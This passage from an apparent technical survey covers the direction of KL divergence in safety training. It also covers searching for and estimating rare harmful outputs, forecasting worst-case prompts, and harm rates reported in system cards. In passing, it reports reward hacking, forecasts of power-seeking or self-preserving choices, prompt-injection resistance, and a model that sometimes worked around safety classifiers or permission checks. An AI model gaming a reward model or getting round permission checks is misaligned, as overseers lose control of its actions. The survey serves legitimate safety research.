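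### Where the training answers come from

Qin and colleagues also trained two versions of their method with the same reverse-KL loss. The teacher writes the training answers in one version, and the student writes them in the other. The table compares both versions with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on MultiJail, where lower scores are better.

| Training | Qwen-3-8B | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
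| None | 21.68 | 22.03 | 21.21 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.08 | 26.03 | 8.48 |
| DPO | 19.53 | 18.70 | 8.44 |
| Self-distillation, teacher's answers | 9.90 | 8.86 | 2.92 |
| Self-distillation, student's answers | 10.04 | 2.48 | 2.03 |

For LLaMA-2, having the student generate the answers cut the success rate from 8.86% to 2.48% with the same divergence. For LLaMA-3, it cut the rate from 2.92% to 2.03%, a slightly larger drop than the one from switching forward KL to reverse KL. For Qwen-3, the source of the answers made almost no difference on this test.

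Supervised fine-tuning made LLaMA-2 less safe on average. It made LLaMA-3 much safer, but the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%, so some attacks may have failed because the model could no longer answer well. Self-distillation on the student's answers left the knowledge score unchanged.

Fu and colleagues similarly compared self-distillation on fresh answers with ThinkSafe, a supervised method. ThinkSafe instructs the model to refuse, keeps the answers that a safety classifier accepts, and trains the model to reproduce them without the instruction. It is a forward-KL fit to a filtered target, and the model writes all the answers before training begins. Over a range of training-set sizes, self-distillation outperformed ThinkSafe on a combined score for harm and over-refusal by an average of 6.6 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 7.6 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter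 DeepSeek model.

They trace the advantage to the start of the answer. When they compared an untrained model with its safety-instructed copy on harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed most over the first ten tokens and much less after the thirtieth. The differences were especially large for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly". Supervised fine-tuning gives every token in an answer the same weight, so most of its loss comes from text after the model has begun to comply or refuse. Self-distillation produces large updates only where the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

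These on-policy methods learn from a teacher's probabilities instead of a reward, so their success doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the framework of Haldar and colleagues to policy gradients. It finds that in safety training with a learned reward model, a hybrid of on-policy and preference-based training reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Fresh samples expose harmful answers during policy-gradient training, but they also expose answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

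### Searching for rare bad outputs

The methods so far learn about a rare harmful answer only if it turns up in their samples or data. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to look for such answers. They call the method RePULSe. The second model's target is

σ(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( −γ · r(y) ),

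which raises the probability of low-reward answers while still favouring those that the policy π is likely to give. The constant γ sets how strongly low rewards count. At each step, the policy gets an ordinary policy-gradient update, plus a second update that lowers the probability of answers drawn approximately from σ.

Zhao and colleagues train the searching model with forward KL so that it covers as many kinds of bad output as possible, because the policy gets no direct correction for any kind the search misses. Mass-covering is supposed to leave harmful outputs in a policy, but here it helps find them.

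In the earlier two-answer calculation, plain reward maximisation took about 450 units of time to cut the harmful probability from 1% to 0.1%. If every answer from the search is harmful and the second update is as strong as the first, each tenfold cut would take at most about 1.2 units. Even a perfect search can't sustain this speed indefinitely. If the rewards differ by 10 points and γ is 1, σ multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 22,000. Once the policy gives fewer than about one harmful answer in 22,000, most answers drawn from σ are harmless, and progress slows again.

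The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a small language model, and the prompt "This man is a". The model wrote at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate exactly how likely it was to use a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler policy gradient reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, as the calculation predicts. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended with a much lower probability. All the methods had nearly the same average reward, so the kind of score that Du and colleagues used would not have shown this difference.

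Zhao and colleagues ran two larger tests on instruction-tuned models, one with 135 million parameters and answers of up to 20 tokens, the other with 1 billion parameters and answers of up to 100 tokens. They trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a threshold. They read examples to set the threshold so that most answers below it were egregiously bad. Every method generated the same number of answers in training, but RePULSe used half of its answers for the search, so its policy received half as many updates. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average reward (including the KL penalty) and the rate of bad answers, though with the smaller model it did so only at low rates of bad answers.

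They also attacked the models by searching for ten-token strings that, added to a prompt, provoke a bad answer. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 samples was bad. RePULSe lowered the success rate compared with the other methods, but the test covered only ten prompts.

RePULSe's advantage depends on how long training runs. Under weaker KL penalties, where the policy was still improving, standard methods that trained for twice as long did better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder in well-trained models, whose bad outputs are so rare that the searching model has little to learn from. The method also produces a model trained to write harmful text, which someone could steal or misuse. Both the search and the two larger tests use the reward model's scores to define bad outputs, so they would miss a bad answer that it wrongly scores highly.

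### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how changing only the direction of KL affects rare harm when the target, data and model stay the same. Go and colleagues fixed the target but measured averages. Fu and colleagues changed the direction and counted harmful answers, but those answers were common. Zhao and colleagues measured a small probability exactly, but did not vary the divergence used to train the policy.

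Most of the parts for such an experiment exist. It could use Zhao and colleagues' two-token outputs and give a reward of 0 to any output with a listed word and 1 to everything else. The list would define harm, so the reward could not contain errors. Suppose the original model uses a listed word in 1% of outputs. At β = 0.1, the tilted target uses one in about one of every two million outputs, and KL to that target is finite in both directions. The filtered target wouldn't work because its reverse KL is infinite.

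The experiment should train two versions for each direction of the divergence, one on the policy's own samples and one on samples from the reference model, with the weights that each case requires. Otherwise, an effect of the source of the answers, which mattered so much for LLaMA-2, could be mistaken for an effect of the divergence. All four versions need the same starting point, the same number of generated answers and several random seeds. At regular intervals, the researchers would calculate the exact total probability of harmful outputs, without truncated sampling, and the KL divergence between the policy's distribution over harmless outputs and the target's.

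A language model can probably match this target closely on a single prompt. If one direction of the divergence left more probability on harmful outputs at first, but the gap closed with further training, the cause would be the speed of learning. The researchers could then create misspecification deliberately by training on many prompts while adjusting only a small part of the model. If a gap appeared only in this version and remained after long training from several starting points, that would be good evidence that the divergence itself determines how much probability a limited model leaves on harmful outputs.

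Longer answers would rule out exact calculation, so the last stage would need many samples. Distinguishing a harm rate of one in 100,000 from two in 100,000 with reasonable confidence takes almost three million answers from each trained model.

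## How rare harmful outputs are measured, and what they add up to in use

Developers who test a model before release face the same shortage of samples. A safety test usually has a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, often with one answer to each. If none of n independent answers is harmful, the 95% upper bound on h is about 3/n, as given earlier.

Finding no harmful outputs in 313 answers is therefore compatible with a harm rate of nearly 1%, and finding none in 10,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.03%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million answers with no harmful ones found. These upper bounds assume that the judge recognises every harmful answer. If it misses half of them, the bounds double.

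In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests and had a judge model score the answers. The table compares one greedy answer per request with 10,000 random samples per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
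|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. A test with few samples per request can therefore rank two models wrongly.

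With this many samples, the judge's false alarms matter too. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the last column even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's figure is only 17.9%, so false alarms are probably rarer than that. If they are equally common for all five models, they explain at most 17.9% of requests for each, so most of Llama's 74% must come from harmful answers.

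### Small probabilities at large scale

If a model gives n independent answers, each harmful with probability h, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − h)^n.

| Harmful mass h | 1,000 answers | 1 million answers | 1 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 99.995% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
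| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

The expected number of harmful answers, nh, differs from the probability of at least one. At a rate of one in a million, a million answers contain one harmful answer on average, but 37% of the time they contain none, and sometimes they contain several. A footnote by Angell and colleagues treats the two quantities as equal in this same case. The expected number is usually the better measure for abusive or misleading replies, but a single answer that helps with a weapon may be enough to do the damage.

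If a million people ask about the barking dog, about five of them get the poisoning advice under the tilted target at β = 0.1, compared with about 9,200 under the forward-KL penalty at the same β. A test with 313 answers would almost certainly find no harmful answers in the first case and about three in the second.

### Measuring one prompt without millions of samples

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, the reweighting technique described earlier. They draw k answers from a second distribution q, in which harmful answers are common, and correct for the difference:

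ĥ = (1/k) · Σ ( π(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) ) · 1[yᵢ is harmful].

Suppose the policy gives the poisoning advice once in 10,000 replies and q gives it half the time. Each harmful reply sampled from q counts as 0.0002, and since half the replies are harmful, the average is 0.0001. With 500 samples, about 250 contribute to the estimate. Drawing 500 replies directly from the policy would turn up no harmful reply 95% of the time.

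The ideal q is the policy restricted to its harmful answers. Every ratio π/q would then equal h, so one sample would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues use a less safe, altered copy of the model and adjust it to minimise the forward KL from the ideal distribution. A mass-covering loss helps to find harm here, as it does in the search by Zhao and colleagues. If q almost never produced some kind of harmful answer that the policy does give, the estimate would usually be too low, and the samples would not reveal the error.

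The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But this check is rough, because ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request to Phi-4, the method gives a probability of five in a trillion, which is far too low to check with 10,000 samples.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a related technique from statistical physics. To make extreme scores common, they multiply each completion's probability by an exponential of its score, the same operation that defines the tilted target. To sample from the resulting distribution, they repeatedly cut a completion at some point, regenerate the rest, and accept or reject the change. They then combine samples drawn at several tilt strengths to recover the original probabilities.

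The example is a small model trained on children's stories, and the rare event is a story that is very hard to read. Readability changes gradually, so each accepted change can bring the text closer to the event. With a yes-or-no harm judge, the method would have no such signal to follow until a harmful answer appeared.

### The few prompts that carry most of the risk

So far, h has described a single prompt. Across many prompts, very different distributions of harmful mass can have almost the same average. If each of 1,000 equally common prompts has a harmful mass of 0.05%, a million replies will include about 500 harmful answers. The total is about the same if 999 of the prompts have a harmful mass of one in a million and the last has 50%.

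In the second situation, one prompt accounts for 99.8% of the harm. A test on 100 randomly chosen prompts leaves it out nine times in ten. When that prompt is left out, the estimated harm rate would be one in a million, 500 times too low, even with 10,000 answers to each of the 100 prompts. Someone who repeats the worst prompt ten times gets at least one harmful answer 0.5% of the time in the first situation and 99.9% of the time in the second.

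The true average probability of a harmful answer over all prompts, h̄, would still be enough to predict how likely any harm is. If a deployment draws n prompts independently and answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − h̄)^n. But rare, high-risk prompts can determine h̄, and a test set may contain none of them. An average harmlessness score, such as the one Du and colleagues used to compare VAR and GRPO, hides both these prompts and rare harmful answers.

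Prompts with nearly the same meaning can differ greatly in how likely they are to produce harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful outputs. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A test that included only the original wording would count that request as safe.

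### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompts will be among many more prompts than anyone has tested. For each query x, they define an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that an answer to x shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the largest p(x) among n queries
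- behaviour frequency, the share of queries for which p(x) exceeds a threshold
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one answer, or 1 − Π( 1 − p(xᵢ) ).

The method first converts each tested query's probability into a score, ψ = −log( −log p ), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a straight line at high scores:

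log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −( log n + b ) / a,

and the forecast probability is exp( −exp(−ψ) ).

On this line, log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should reach about −2.7 at one query in 10,000 and −1.8 at one in 100,000. In this example, the worst of 1,000 test queries elicits harm once in 10,000 answers, and the worst of 100,000 should do so in about 1.7% of answers.

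In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a key word in it, instead of sampling answers and judging them. They compared their method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

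| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, from 100 to 1,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

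A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated p by sampling up to 500 answers per query. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities had to be large enough to show up in a few hundred samples. Jones and colleagues also forecast which system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The predicted probabilities for the worst prompt were off by 0.05 on average.

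All of these forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. New kinds of users break that assumption, as do attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The line also depends on just ten queries. It can't account for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test and follows a different pattern.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries and report a close match. Their test was easier because the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. They also split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request generally appeared in both sets.

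### Rare triggers in small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token. The models always output their most likely next token, so the only randomness is in the prompt. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions in which each token is independent of the others. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution to get nearly exact probabilities. For tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they then tested estimators that could run the model only 65,536 times.

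One group of estimators uses importance sampling to search for prompts that trigger the token. Another group, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such a prompt. Its best version records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both groups did better than plain sampling.

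Wu and Hilton still see a use for the second group, because sometimes nobody can find a trigger. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. They also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the bad cases that the search finds. With activation extrapolation, it might also reduce failures that no search has found.

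The ranking of estimators depends on how one scores their errors. Wu and Hilton's loss is p/q − log(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Searches that found no trigger often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

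Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this loss with one that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also add an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the remaining samples pass each of eight successive thresholds, for example, the event has a probability of one in 100 million. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, this estimator beat the best activation method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that may suit a safety audit. All of this evidence comes from single tokens in tiny models, which is very different from judging whole answers for harm.

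### What truncated sampling removes

Harm in use also depends on how the software picks tokens. Ji and colleagues point out that truncated sampling keeps only part of the model's support. This rules out a harmful answer that needs one very unlikely token, perhaps at the point where the model would otherwise refuse.

A harmful answer can also be rare without containing an unlikely token. If it has 100 tokens and each has a 90% probability given the ones before, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 38,000. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 95% keeps all of these tokens and makes the answer more likely, because it rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. If the kept tokens hold exactly 95% of the probability at each step, the answer's probability rises to about one in 220.

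Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of truncation, since it keeps only one token at each step. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding gave harmful answers to about five of the 313 requests. For those requests, as with the attacker's prompt earlier, truncation keeps the harmful answer, and the model gives it every time. A harm rate measured with truncation applies only to a deployment with the same settings.

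### Checking answers before the user gets them

A developer can also check each finished answer and resample until one passes, as Kim and colleagues did after training. Resampling from the original model reproduces the filtered target exactly, but it takes an average of 100 attempts on the attacker's prompt. Training the model first reduces the number of attempts needed when most answers fail. In their second experiment, the model had to give an unhappy story a very positive ending, and forward-KL training raised the share of acceptable stories from 0.5% to 30.6%.

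Instructing the model to meet the requirement also raised that share, but it made the texts less varied. In the experiment with the word "amazing", the instructed model's texts had more two-word phrases in common with one another than the filtered target's texts did, even after the same check. The filtered target scored 0.32 on this measure of repetition, the trained model 0.34 and the instructed model 0.44.

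A checker's mistakes do more damage when most answers are harmful. Suppose a checker accepts all harmless answers but misses a share m of the harmful ones. Resampling until it accepts an answer leaves a harmful mass of

h·m / ( h·m + 1 − h ).

The developer could instead return a fixed refusal after the first rejection, which leaves h·m. The table uses m = 1%.

| Policy before checking | Harmful mass | After resampling | With a refusal instead |
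|---|---|---|---|
| Dog prompt, reference model | 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Attacker's prompt, reference model | 99% | 50% | 0.99% |
| Attacker's prompt, tilted target at β = 0.1 | 0.45% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |

On the attacker's prompt, resampling gives the checker dozens of chances to make a mistake, and half of the accepted answers are harmful. Refusing after one rejection is much safer, though it withholds the rare harmless answer. Once training has made harmful answers uncommon, the two policies are equally safe, and resampling keeps the variety of answers.

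The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of training, which is false if the checker is the same reward model that guided the training. Training removes the harmful answers that the reward model scores low, so the ones that remain are mostly those it scores highly, like the polite version of the poisoning advice. For these, m could be close to 100%. A checker whose mistakes differ from the reward model's is therefore more useful than its accuracy on ordinary test answers suggests.

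### Rates observed in released models

Published safety results for large commercial models rarely yield a value of h. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also ran these tests without the additional safeguards in its products. The scores can show whether one model does better than another on hard cases, but not how often users receive harmful answers.

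Some of the card's other results are closer to the quantities in this section. In one test, an automated attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate corresponds to (1 − h)^n. In tests of hidden instructions in web pages and documents, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, a thousand attacks would have an 88% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier model. By the 3/n rule, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

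Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Monitoring of internal use found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks to finish a user's task. A rate just under 0.01% would produce almost 100 such cases in a million completions.

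Anthropic found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. These instructions don't change the model's weights, so a harm rate describes a model together with its prompt and settings.

None of these rates shows which direction of KL leaves more harm, because developers usually train released models in several stages, combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or preference training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. In the comparison by Angell and colleagues, 74% of requests drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B and 18% did from Olmo-3-7B, but the two models come from different developers and differ in their data and training stages, any of which could account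 for the gap.
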